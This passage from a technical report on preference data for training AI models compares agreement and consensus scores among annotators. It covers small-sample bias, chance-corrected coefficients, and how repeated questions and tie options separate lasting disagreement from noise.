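| 2 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 3 *bac* | 5/9 | 13/27 | 17/27 |

The last row shows the disagreement that the dominance test left open. The average-margin score puts ONE DISSENTER ahead (0.67 against 0.56), while the squared-margin score puts it slightly behind (0.44 against 0.48). ONE DISSENTER has a majority winner and the other profile does not, so a higher squared-margin score can go with a less coherent target. In the table, a two-to-one split on every pair scores anywhere from 0.11 to 0.56 depending on γ, so a figure for "agreement" means little without the value of γ.

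Both scores can be converted into probabilities. For a randomly chosen pair of responses, the probability that a random annotator sides with the majority is (1 + average-margin score)/2. In TWO DISSENTERS this is 2/3, so majority labels would contradict a third of the individual choices. The probability that two randomly drawn annotators agree is (1 + squared-margin score)/2, if the same person may be drawn twice.

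The squared-margin score is called "corrected" in the literature because it meets that last condition. Hays's older measure, the average agreement between all pairs of different people, changes when a group is copied. If two people hold *abc* and one holds *cba*, their average agreement is 1/3. Doubling that group gives TWO DISSENTERS, which has the same proportions of opinion but an average agreement of 7/15. The squared-margin score is 1/9 for both groups.

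If there is no majority cycle, the average-margin score also measures how close annotators are to the best single ranking. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the score is a rescaled total of the disagreements between individual annotators and the pairwise majorities. In TWO DISSENTERS, the average swap distance to *abc* is 1 out of a possible 3. CYCLE has the same score, but even the closest ranking there has an average distance of 4/3.

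Neither the average-margin score nor the squared-margin score needs full rankings. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) classifies measures by how many responses annotators must choose among at once, and both scores need only choices between two. Ordinary preference data are therefore enough, provided they cover every pair. If a prompt has only two responses, the scores reduce to |m| and m².

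### Which axioms suit preference data

Of these axioms, neutrality is the hardest to accept for preference data. Suppose responses a and b give the same answer in different layouts, while c adds dangerous instructions. In one group, half the annotators hold *abc* and half hold *bac*, so the annotators disagree only about layout. In another, half hold *abc* and half hold *acb*, so they disagree about whether the dangerous response c is better than the safe response b. Both groups have one tied pair and two unanimous pairs. Neutrality requires them to have the same score, which is 2/3 on either formula.

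Zhang and colleagues found that length and format cause more disagreement than safety in both datasets they studied, so an unweighted score for such data would mostly reflect taste in style.

A developer can drop neutrality and keep the other axioms of Theorem 2 by using a score that Alcalde–Unzu and Vorsatz describe in an appendix, which gives each pair a fixed weight before averaging the margins. They introduced it to prove that neutrality is not redundant and didn't recommend it, but it suits this problem well. If the layout pair has weight 1 and the two safety pairs have weight 5 each, the group that differs about layout scores 10/11 (0.91) and the group that differs about safety scores 6/11 (0.55). The axioms don't determine the weights, which are a value judgment, and a developer who picks them after seeing the disagreements could produce almost any result. Weighting also doesn't solve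 the other problem, because the score still ties CYCLE with TWO DISSENTERS, and TWO CAMPS with ALL ORDERS.

Anonymity is reasonable if the annotators are a sample of the people the model will serve, but less so if some annotators know more than others. In MultiPref, for example, an anonymous score would give the experts' and crowdworkers' judgments equal weight. Replication invariance is right for describing opinion in a population, but it does not account for the amount of evidence. A three-to-one split scores the same with four annotators as with four thousand, even though small groups tend to look more united than the population they come from.

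Concordance excludes a score that a developer might want. This score, also from the appendix, halves the value of every pair that isn't unanimous. With six annotators, a pair scores 0, 1/6, 1/3 or 1 as the majority grows from three to six, so the last dissenter affects the score much more than the others do. That may be an advantage for safety questions, where one objection can reveal a problem that five people missed.

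All of these scores treat opinions as rankings, which discards the strength of preference. *A cardinal dissensus measure based on the Mahalanobis distance* (González-Arteaga, Alcantud and de Andrés Calle, 2015) illustrates the loss with two people who value a pair of public goods. One values them at €1 and €2, the other at €10 and €90, so their rankings agree perfectly but their valuations are far apart. For numerical ratings, the paper proposes averaging a squared distance between the answers of each pair of people. The distance can give some items more weight than others, and can adjust for correlation between items so that closely related questions don't count as separate disagreements. It is neutral only when all items have equal weight and no correlation. This approach could suit the ratings in HelpSteer2, but two annotators with identical preferences would appear to disagree if one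 of them gave lower marks overall.

### Scores outside the family

Other measures drop some of the axioms and might avoid the ties. *Consensus measures generated by weighted Kemeny distances on linear orders* (García-Lapresta and Pérez-Román, 2010) describes Bosch's weaker definition, which requires a consensus measure to be anonymous and neutral, and to reach 1 only when everyone has the same ranking. One of the measures Bosch studied is 1 for a unanimous group and 0 for any other. It violates monotonicity because it does not rise as a group moves towards unanimity. It is also useless for real preference data, because a single slip by one annotator in ten thousand reduces it to 0.

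García-Lapresta and Pérez-Román wanted disagreements about the best responses to count more than those about the worst. They start from the swap distance between two annotators but weight each disagreement by the position at which it occurs. In their example with four responses and weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, two rankings are at distance 1 if they differ only in the order of the top two responses, and at distance 1/3 if they differ only in the order of the bottom two. The agreement score is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between annotators to the largest possible distance. The score is still neutral because the weights belong to positions and not to particular responses, but it does not satisfy independence because the effect of a swap depends on the pair's position in the ranking.

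In *Do we agree?* (2010, published in a journal in 2016), Alcalde–Unzu and Vorsatz keep the majority margins but give more weight to pairs whose members beat many of the other responses. Each pair's weight is 1 plus α times the number of other responses that its two members beat, with a tie counting as half a win. Larger values of α make these wins count more, and α = 0 gives the average-margin score.

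They motivate the change with two groups of three people. In the first, two people rank the responses *abc* and one ranks them *bca*. In the second, the rankings are *abc*, *acb* and *bac*. Each group has one unanimous pair and two pairs split two to one, so the average-margin score is 5/9 for both. Both groups also have the majority order *abc*, but the first is unanimous only about the order of its two lowest responses, b and c, while the second is unanimous about the order of a and c. With α = 1, the first group's score drops to 4/9 and the second's stays at 5/9.

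The adjustment has little effect when there are many responses. In the earlier example, annotators agree about the lower 97 of 100 responses and divide over the top three as in CYCLE. Their average-margin score is 0.9996. With α = 1 it becomes 0.9992, still close to the maximum of 1 even though they can't agree on a winner. A developer who cares mainly about the best response would do better to score only the leading candidates.

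Kendall's W, an older statistic available in standard software, compares the spread of the responses' average ranks with the largest possible spread. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) used it to check that four annotators agreed well enough to serve as the standard for choosing an automated judge. When all alternatives are equally common, average ranks put responses in the same order as Borda scores, so W measures how clearly the Borda rule separates the responses.

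The next table applies these measures to the five profiles, with position weights of 2/3 and 1/3 for the weighted distances.

| Profile | Unanimous or not | Weighted distances | Pairs weighted by importance | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONE DISSENTER | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| TWO DISSENTERS | 0 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| CYCLE | 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |
| TWO CAMPS | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| ALL ORDERS | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

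Two of the measures, the weighted distances and Kendall's W, separate CYCLE from TWO DISSENTERS, but neither tests for cycles. The weighted distances give CYCLE a lower score because 12 of its 15 pairs of annotators have different favourites, compared with 8 in TWO DISSENTERS. Kendall's W is 0 whenever all responses have the same average rank, whether the cause is a cycle, two camps or a complete scatter.

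None of the measures separates TWO CAMPS from ALL ORDERS. Weighted distances compare whole rankings, which could distinguish the two, but averaging loses that information. Polarization indices avoid this by measuring how well two rankings, instead of one, can represent the group.

The wider literature offers few alternatives. Faliszewski and colleagues found that most other measures either generalize the average-margin score, correlate highly with it on their data, or take too few distinct values to be informative. In their 2026 paper on approval elections, Faliszewski and colleagues still list a deeper study of agreement scores for rankings as future work.

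### Use on model-training data

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied these axiomatic scores to data for training AI models. In RLHF, researchers have used axioms to judge ways of combining preferences, as in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), rather than to measure how much those preferences agree. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that some standard axioms may not apply to reward models, which must generalize to responses that nobody has judged. It also says there is room for more explicit thought about which types of disagreement matter.

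Measures closely related to both scores are already in use under other names. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) selected the examples that divided annotators most to test how well reward models and automated judges track human ratings. One of its selection methods used Gini impurity, the chance that two random annotators give different labels, and another used the share of annotators outside the majority. With only two possible labels, these equal (1 − m²)/2 and (1 − |m|)/2, so they are the squared-margin and average-margin scores reversed to measure disagreement.

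*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) defined agreement as the majority's share among ten annotators, which is (1 + |m|)/2, and used it to evaluate trained models. Where people were almost evenly split between two actions, a single model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average.

Creators of preference datasets more often report the plain agreement rate between annotators. For *TaP* (2025), a system that generates preference data automatically, the rate among human annotators was close to 80% on 300 samples. Two people answering at random would agree half the time, so the squared-margin score is a better guide. If no one declares a tie, 80% agreement corresponds to a squared-margin score of 0.6.

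Even that figure can describe very different datasets. Annotators could be unanimous on 60% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 40%, or they could divide about 89 to 11 on every pair. The average-margin score is 0.60 for the first dataset and 0.77 for the second. It equals the earlier score only if every pair is either unanimous or tied, so a developer who reports both can tell whether disagreement is concentrated in a few questions or spread over all of them.

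## Scoring agreement from a few annotators and across many prompts

The axioms behind the agreement scores assume that a developer observes every member of the group. Preference datasets contain only a few people's choices on each prompt, and a small sample tends to look more united than the population it came from. A simple correction removes this bias from the squared-margin score if at least two people judged each pair of responses.

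### Why small samples look united

Suppose nobody has a preference between two responses, so every annotator decides by tossing a fair coin. The true majority margin is 0, and so are the true values of both agreement scores. But four annotators split evenly only 3/8 of the time. They split three to one half of the time and all agree 1/8 of the time. The absolute margins for these splits are 0, 1/2 and 1, so the expected average-margin score is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.375. The expected squared-margin score is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.25.

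| Annotators tossing coins | Expected average-margin score | Expected squared-margin score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.01 |

With n annotators, the expected squared-margin score is exactly 1/n. The average-margin score shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving its bias takes about four times as many annotators.

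When a prompt has only one annotator, its agreement score is always 1 and can't measure consensus, which rules out some well-known datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists one annotator per prompt for both HH, Anthropic's collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected new judgments for a dataset of this kind. The new annotators matched the original labels 59% of the time, but the researchers could not compare agreement within the two groups because each item had only one original label.

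If people lean one way, with a true margin of μ, the expected squared-margin score is μ² + (1 − μ²)/n. Saravanan and colleagues derive the same error term, (1 − μ²)/n, for their own estimates. The error is largest for evenly divided pairs, which makes them look more like pairs on which people agree. It also makes scores hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of annotators per pair. With three annotators per pair, a population that chooses at random has an expected score of 0.333, which is higher than the 0.325 expected from a population that splits 75 to 25 with ten annotators per pair.

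The same bias appears in related measures. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that when a language model's repeated answers are sampled only a few times, the share of the most common answer is too high on average, because which answer is most common depends partly on chance. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proves that its measure of ambiguity is too low on average at every sample size, though the bias shrinks with each extra label.

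### Comparing only different people

The remedy is to count how often two different annotators agree. If k of n annotators prefer the first response, the share of annotator pairs that agree is

P = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Averaged over all pairs of responses, this is Hays's measure, average tau. If annotators are a random sample, any two of them agree with the same probability as two random members of the population, which is (1 + μ²)/2. Averaging over annotator pairs doesn't change that expected value, so P is unbiased. Rearranging gives the corrected squared-margin score for one pair of responses:

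2P − 1 = (n·m² − 1)/(n − 1),

where m is the observed margin.

| Split among four annotators | Uncorrected squared margin | Share of annotator pairs that agree | Corrected squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

A three-to-one vote has a corrected score of 0 because half of the annotator pairs agree, the average expected if annotators tossed coins. An even split has a negative score, which offsets the positive scores from votes that are unanimous by luck. The corrected scores therefore average 0 over many pairs of responses judged by coin toss. Replacing the negative scores with 0 reintroduces the bias.

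Average tau violates replication invariance. In the earlier example, copying a group that split two to one raised average tau from 1/3 to 7/15. The rise comes from pairs of a person and their own copy, which always agree.

The axiom suits a whole population, where that change is a defect because the proportions of opinion are the same, but it is misleading for a sample, where the change is correct. Six separate people who split four to two are stronger evidence of a majority than three who split two to one, and the unbiased estimates are 7/15 for the six and 1/3 for the three. The uncorrected squared-margin score is the same for both groups because it treats the sample's proportions as if they were the population's.

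No similar correction exists for the average-margin score. The expected value of any score calculated from n annotators is a polynomial in the share of people who prefer the first response, but the absolute margin is not a polynomial because it has a sharp corner at an even split. A developer can still bound the average-margin score, which lies between the squared-margin score and its square root. If the squared-margin score is 0.25, for example, the average-margin score is between 0.25 and 0.5.

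### Kappa, alpha and agreement by chance

Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha instead of an agreement score. All three have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two annotators who both use the same label most of the time will often agree, even if neither looks at the items. Chance-corrected agreement coefficients adjust for this problem, which is separate from sampling bias.

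The statistics differ in how they calculate chance agreement. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), Meg and Owen label the same ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Meg labels two items 1, and Owen labels four items 1. The table shows the results of applying Krippendorff's method and the two kappa formulas in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) to their labels.

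| Statistic | Source of chance agreement | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each person labels at random at their own rates | 0.560 | 0.091 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Both people label at random at the pooled rates | 0.580 | 0.048 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two different labels drawn from the 20 they gave | 0.558 | 0.095 |

Krippendorff's alpha never compares a label with itself, which corrects its estimate of chance agreement for small samples. It also accepts missing labels and can give large differences between ratings more weight than small ones. But *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) found that the usual estimate of alpha and its confidence interval perform poorly in small but realistic samples. It recommends a jackknife, which recalculates alpha repeatedly, leaving out part of the data each time.

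Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare. For *BAIT* (2026), two annotators looked for signs of the bandwagon effect in 50 news articles. One marked three articles and the other marked four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, but chance agreement was 0.87, so kappa was only 0.23. These counts imply that they marked only one article in common, and that their other 44 agreements were on articles neither marked. The low kappa reflects their trouble agreeing on where the effect was present. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a more extreme case in which kappa is negative despite high agreement.

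With preference data, the order in which responses are recorded can produce the same effect. Suppose 90% of people prefer model A's response to model B's on every prompt, so two random people agree 82% of the time. If the dataset always records A's response first, 90% of the labels are "first", chance agreement is also 82%, and kappa is 0. If the developer shuffles the order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64, even though nobody's preference has changed. The kappa of 0 reflects that annotators' preferences are split the same way on every prompt, not that they disagree about which response is better.

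Shuffling the order makes the two labels about equally common. If there are also no ties, Fleiss' kappa is then 2P − 1, the corrected squared-margin score. A kappa of 0.25 therefore matches a population that splits 75 to 25 on every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable, which would require a split of about 89 to 11. That standard is sensible for a task with right answers, but people with different tastes can fall well below it without making mistakes.

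*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends using these statistics instead of percent agreement. When annotators choose between two responses shown in shuffled order, it matters little which measure researchers report, because they can calculate either one from the other.

### When annotators see only some pairs

Few datasets have the same annotators on every item. Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022), in *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, leave out items with only one label, calculate the share of agreeing annotator pairs for each remaining item, and then average over those items. They prove that deleting labels at random does not change the expected result, as long as each item keeps at least two.

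Missing labels must be unrelated to agreement. The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* meets this condition because each of its 15,000 participants saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60, which gives about 5,000 people per prompt. The standard release of HelpSteer2 does not meet it, because its creators removed samples with high disagreement.

Adding annotators where people disagree can also bias the average result. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion, which is an efficient use of money. But if divisive prompts have ten annotators and the rest have two, weighting each prompt by its number of annotators minus one gives a divisive prompt nine times the weight of any other prompt. Nørregaard and Derczynski found that this weighting gave more stable estimates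 than equal weights in six of eight labelling tasks, but equal weights are safer when the number of annotators depends on expected disagreement.

Equal weights do not help if the developer adds annotators after seeing the first labels. Suppose a third person judges a pair only when the first two disagree. If annotators choose at random, the first two agree half of the time, which gives an agreement share of 1. Otherwise, the third label produces a two-to-one split and a share of 1/3. The average is then 2/3 instead of 1/2. Using only the first two labels removes the bias. HelpSteer2 has between three and five annotators per pair, so anyone who scores it first needs to know how its creators chose the number.

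Comparisons are also missing when annotators only pick a favourite from several responses, as they did for Community Alignment. Someone who picks *a* doesn't reveal whether they prefer *b* to *c*. Suppose eight people hold the ranking *abc*, one holds *bac* and one holds *cab*. Nine of the ten prefer *b* to *c*, but only the two who picked *b* or *c* reveal a preference between them, and they disagree. The pair looks evenly split, although the true margin is 0.8. More annotators would not fix this, because the people who reveal a preference between *b* and *c* are not a random sample. To score every pair, a developer needs to assign pairs at random or ask for full rankings.

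### Reporting a whole dataset

A mean score over prompts can hide the fact that people agree on some prompts and are divided on others. For a complete population, comparing the average-margin and squared-margin scores shows whether disagreement is concentrated in a few prompts. With a sample, whether this comparison can show that depends on the number of annotators. The table shows two populations that both have a true squared-margin score of 0.5.

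| Population | Three annotators: 3–0 | 2–1 | Four annotators: 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the pairs unanimous, half evenly split | 62.5% | 37.5% | 56% | 25% | 19% |
| Every pair split about 85 to 15 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 53% | 38% | 9% |

With three annotators per pair and shuffled responses, the two populations produce the same data, however many prompts the dataset contains. The chance that all three agree is (1 + 3μ²)/4, so the overall frequency of unanimous votes depends only on the mean squared margin. With four annotators, the chance of an even split is 3(1 − μ²)²/8, which also depends on how much the margins vary between prompts, so the fourth annotator is much more useful than the small gain in precision suggests.

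MultiPref has four annotators per pair, but some are crowdworkers and others are experts, so they are not four draws from one population. Community Alignment is better suited to scoring agreement because it has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

The observed split on a single prompt is still weak evidence of how the population would split. In the mixed population above, one in nine of the unanimous votes comes from a pair on which people are evenly divided. When four annotators all prefer the same response, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that prefers it runs from 40% to 100%. With ten unanimous annotators, it runs from 69% to 100%. A general bound from Saravanan and colleagues guarantees that, with 185 annotators, the estimated margin is within 0.2 of the true margin 95% of the time, though about 100 would usually be enough. *Are we chasing ghosts?*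 (2026) found that estimates of polarization improve little beyond about 20 annotators per item.

A useful report would give the corrected mean, the frequency of each split, and the number of annotators per pair. It would also estimate the distribution of true margins that could have produced those splits, with uncertainty intervals. A histogram of the observed margins can't replace this estimate, because chance makes the observed margins more spread out than the true ones.

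The intervals also need to account for annotators who judge many prompts. One way to do this is to resample whole annotators as well as prompts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking raters across items increased the number of raters needed for reliable comparisons, in one test from 40 to 100 per item. A developer can also average within each annotator before averaging across annotators, to check whether a few prolific annotators dominate the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) did this for one of its measures, and the results changed by less than one point in each category.

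### What the annotator pool can represent

The number of comparisons in a dataset can mislead readers about how many people it represents. HH has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each. Even if those annotators were a random sample of users, an estimate of the share of users with some lasting preference could be off by about 9 percentage points in either direction. They were not a random sample, and no interval calculated from their choices includes the error from how they were selected.

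Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators, hired through a data-labelling platform. A subset of 2,215 is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset's creators avoid calling this subset representative because, unlike the sample in their separate national survey, it was not matched on education and region. *PLURAL* (2026) excluded PRISM from its comparisons on the grounds that PRISM lacks diversity of values and leans heavily towards Western countries.

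An unbalanced pool of annotators can make a divided population look united. Suppose two equally large countries are each unanimous but prefer opposite responses. Two random people from the combined population agree half of the time, so the squared-margin score is 0. If 80% of the annotators come from one country, two of them agree 68% of the time, and the corrected score is 0.36. The correction for small samples doesn't fix this, because 0.36 is the right score for the pool. If the developer knows each annotator's country, reweighting the annotators to match the population would bring the score back to 0. Reweighting would not work for a group with no annotators, or for a division the developer never recorded.

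Detailed instructions can make annotators' judgments differ from the public's in another way. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers developed categories of television violence with a strong focus on agreement between labellers. They achieved that agreement, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

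## Separating lasting disagreement from noise and forced choices

A split vote is ambiguous even when the pool of annotators is perfectly representative. If annotators are unsure, a developer should average out the noise. If they hold firm opposite views, the developer should consider serving groups differently. If they had no preference but had to choose, the developer should ask a better question. Developers can distinguish these cases by repeating questions and letting annotators decline to choose, but not by collecting more anonymous forced choices.

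### What a forced choice leaves open

Saravanan and colleagues model each annotator as having stable leanings on a given pair of responses. On any occasion the annotator's real answer is +1 (the first response is better), −1 (the second is better) or 0 (no strict preference). Someone's average answer over many occasions lies between −1 and 1. Three quantities then describe the population:

- **Average direction (μ)** is the mean of these personal averages. It equals the majority margin.
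- **Persistent disagreement (τ)** is the variance of the personal averages. It is 0 if everyone has the same leanings and 1 if two equal groups always give opposite answers.
- **The no-preference share (α)** is the share of answers that are really 0.

When the form forces a choice, the model assumes that people with no preference toss a fair coin. It follows from these definitions that

1 = μ² + τ + α + ε,

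where ε is the variation that remains within each person's own strict choices. The first term is the squared margin, so this equation divides everything that an agreement score counts as disagreement into three parts.

Anonymous forced choices reveal μ and nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ, α and ε can divide up the remaining 1 − μ² in any proportions, with the one further limit that α can't exceed 1 − |μ|. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the first response, so μ is 0.4 and μ² is 0.16. Persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and the no-preference share anything from 0 to 0.6. Three very different populations would produce the same 70–30 split:

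- Everyone is alike and picks the first response 70% of the time (τ = 0, α = 0).
- 70% always prefer the first response and 30% always prefer the second (τ = 0.84, α = 0).
- 40% always prefer the first response and the other 60% have no preference (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6).

Mixtures of such populations produce the values in between. Because the populations produce identical data, any procedure for telling two of them apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however large the sample.

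Treating the choices of people with no preference as fair coin flips is optimistic. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and all pick the longer response, while the other 60% have preferences that split evenly. The forced choices then show a false 70–30 majority for the longer response, so even μ is wrong.

The next table shows how two extra kinds of question separate the three explanations of an even split.

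| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | People decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### Asking the same person twice

Two answers from one person share that person's leanings, whereas two answers from different people share only the leanings of the population. If a person's answers are otherwise independent, different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person's two answers disagree with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting gives

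τ = 2 × (disagreement across people − disagreement within people).

Suppose two annotators disagree 42% of the time and annotators contradict their own earlier answers 20% of the time. Then τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44. A 42% disagreement rate implies a 70–30 split, for which the maximum τ is 0.84, so lasting differences account for about half of the disagreement. The other 0.40 is α and ε combined. Repeated questions can't separate them, because someone with no preference and someone who keeps changing their mind both give unpredictable answers.

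The formula depends on the second answer being a fresh judgment. If annotators remember what they said and repeat it, they look more settled than they are. In the example, if 40% of the repeat answers came from memory, disagreement within people would fall from 20% to 12% and the estimate of τ would rise from 0.44 to 0.60. A real change of opinion between sessions counts as noise, so it lowers the estimate.

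Screen position can also violate the assumption. Someone with no preference who always clicks the response on the left will seem perfectly consistent if both showings of a pair use the same order, and will contradict themselves every time if the second showing reverses it. Randomizing the order on each showing avoids both errors.

There is little data on how often people repeat their choices between model responses. In a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) when the original answer had been "slightly better" and 74% in the other 46 comparisons. The paper then tested models only on the clear preferences. The scale included "about the same", so a failure to repeat was not always a reversal. But if people disagreed with themselves 32% of the time on a forced-choice form, τ could be at most 0.36, because different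 people disagree with each other no more than half the time on average.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found more stable judgments on a different task, rating how similar two responses are. The paper reports that individual annotators were highly consistent when they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Agreement between people was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Together, these results suggest persistent disagreement, though it may come from people using the five-point scale differently.

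### Letting people decline to choose

If people can decline to choose, the share who decline measures α directly. The average direction is then the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second, with no assumption about how people without a preference choose when forced to. This would show that the majority for length is false, because the 40% with no preference would no longer count towards it.

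The share of people who decline to choose does not measure lasting disagreement. If 10% decline and the rest split evenly, those who chose may hold firm views or may be guessing. A developer therefore needs both remedies to measure all three quantities.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reported that annotation guidelines for preference datasets typically excluded ties, and suggested that forcing annotators to pick a winner had probably pushed the data towards the Bradley-Terry model. MultiPref is an exception, since it lets annotators declare a tie.

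A single "no preference" button is still ambiguous because people may use it for two equally good responses, two equally bad ones, or two that they can't compare, so a separate button for each case is better. People may also press "no preference" to save effort, or choose a side to seem cooperative. In surveys, adding a "don't know" option can substantially change the distribution of answers, so α partly depends on how the form presents the "no preference" option.

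### How many answers the estimates need

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes for sorting pairs of responses into three groups, depending on whether a developer should average out the disagreement, personalize, or ask another question. They sort each pair by comparing τ and α with thresholds that the developer chooses. By their formulas, if a pair's true values are both at least 0.2 from the thresholds, then 15,320 anonymous choices, 3,830 repeated choices and 240 answers with an option to decline are enough to sort that one pair correctly with 95% probability.

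These are worst-case guarantees, and smaller samples did well in simulation. The tests used 512 anonymous choices per pair, with 2 to 64 repeat answers and 2 to 64 answers that included an option to decline. Only using both repeats and the option to decline reliably led to the right decision. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real people remember, waver and decline as the model assumes.

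Collecting even 64 repeats for every pair would be far too expensive for an ordinary dataset. But the formula for τ also holds for averages, so a few repeats on each of many pairs are enough to estimate how much of the disagreement in the whole dataset is lasting, though not to identify the pairs where it occurs.

### Linking answers to different questions

Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result about rewards. No estimator in a broad class can consistently recover, from anonymous choices, the variance across people in the reward gap between two responses. The class covers most practical methods that fit a model by minimizing a loss over the data. They also prove that anonymous data isn't enough to identify which response has the highest average reward.

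Pairs of choices by the same person are enough to estimate the variance approximately. If p is the share of people who choose a response, J is the chance that one person chooses it on two occasions, and s is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average reward gap, then

variance of the reward gap ≈ (J − p²) / s².

The numerator is τ/4. In the example with τ = 0.44, p is 0.70 and J is 0.60, so the numerator is 0.60 − 0.70² = 0.11. The formula comes from an expansion around the average reward gap, so it is least accurate when people differ a lot.

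The method trains a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then uses that model to predict J, so no one has to answer the same question twice. A developer could apply it to an existing dataset that records who gave each answer, but the result depends on how well the model predicts repeated answers, which are absent from its training data.

Asking each annotator two different questions can be informative without such a model. Suppose each annotator compares a with b and then b with c. Each question alone gives an even split in both TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS, but the pairs of answers differ. In TWO CAMPS, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, and everyone who prefers b to a also prefers c to b. In ALL ORDERS, only two of the six annotators fit either pattern.

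Several proofs generalize this idea. Halpern and colleagues summarize work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, who assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. One comparison per person is not enough to show how preferences are distributed, but two are, under some mild conditions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that one graded comparison, which also records how strongly a person prefers the winner, can replace those two comparisons. Where binary choices are not enough, Chidambaram and colleagues argue for asking about three responses at a time. Saravanan and colleagues describe that work as complementary to their own, because repeats show whether lasting differences exist and rankings can then show what those differences are.

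These results assume that real preferences are a weighted sum of the features a language model represents. That may not be true, and a developer can't easily check it. Repeating questions doesn't require this assumption, so it is the safer way to establish that lasting disagreement exists.

### When inconsistency is mistaken for noise

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences are not genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including a classic finding that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They then looked for similar behaviour in two datasets.

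Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers read the cases and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a judgment formed on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these figures don't measure how common the problem is.

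In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. No prompts were repeated, so the researchers instead compared three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

Their most striking result uses another measure, the inconsistency ratio. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated the variance of the annotator's ratings across at least five prompts on that theme. They then divided this by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything the annotator had rated. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all the prompts they rated.

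Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). On average, the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments rather than adding symmetric noise.

The ratio does not support that conclusion, because it compares ratings of different prompts. For example, five prompts about self-harm might range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. An annotator who rates all five at 95 gets a low ratio. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gets a higher ratio and a lower average, but might give the same ratings a month later. The correlation may mean that lenient annotators draw more distinctions within a theme. Finding out whether they are also less reliable would require asking them the same questions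 again.

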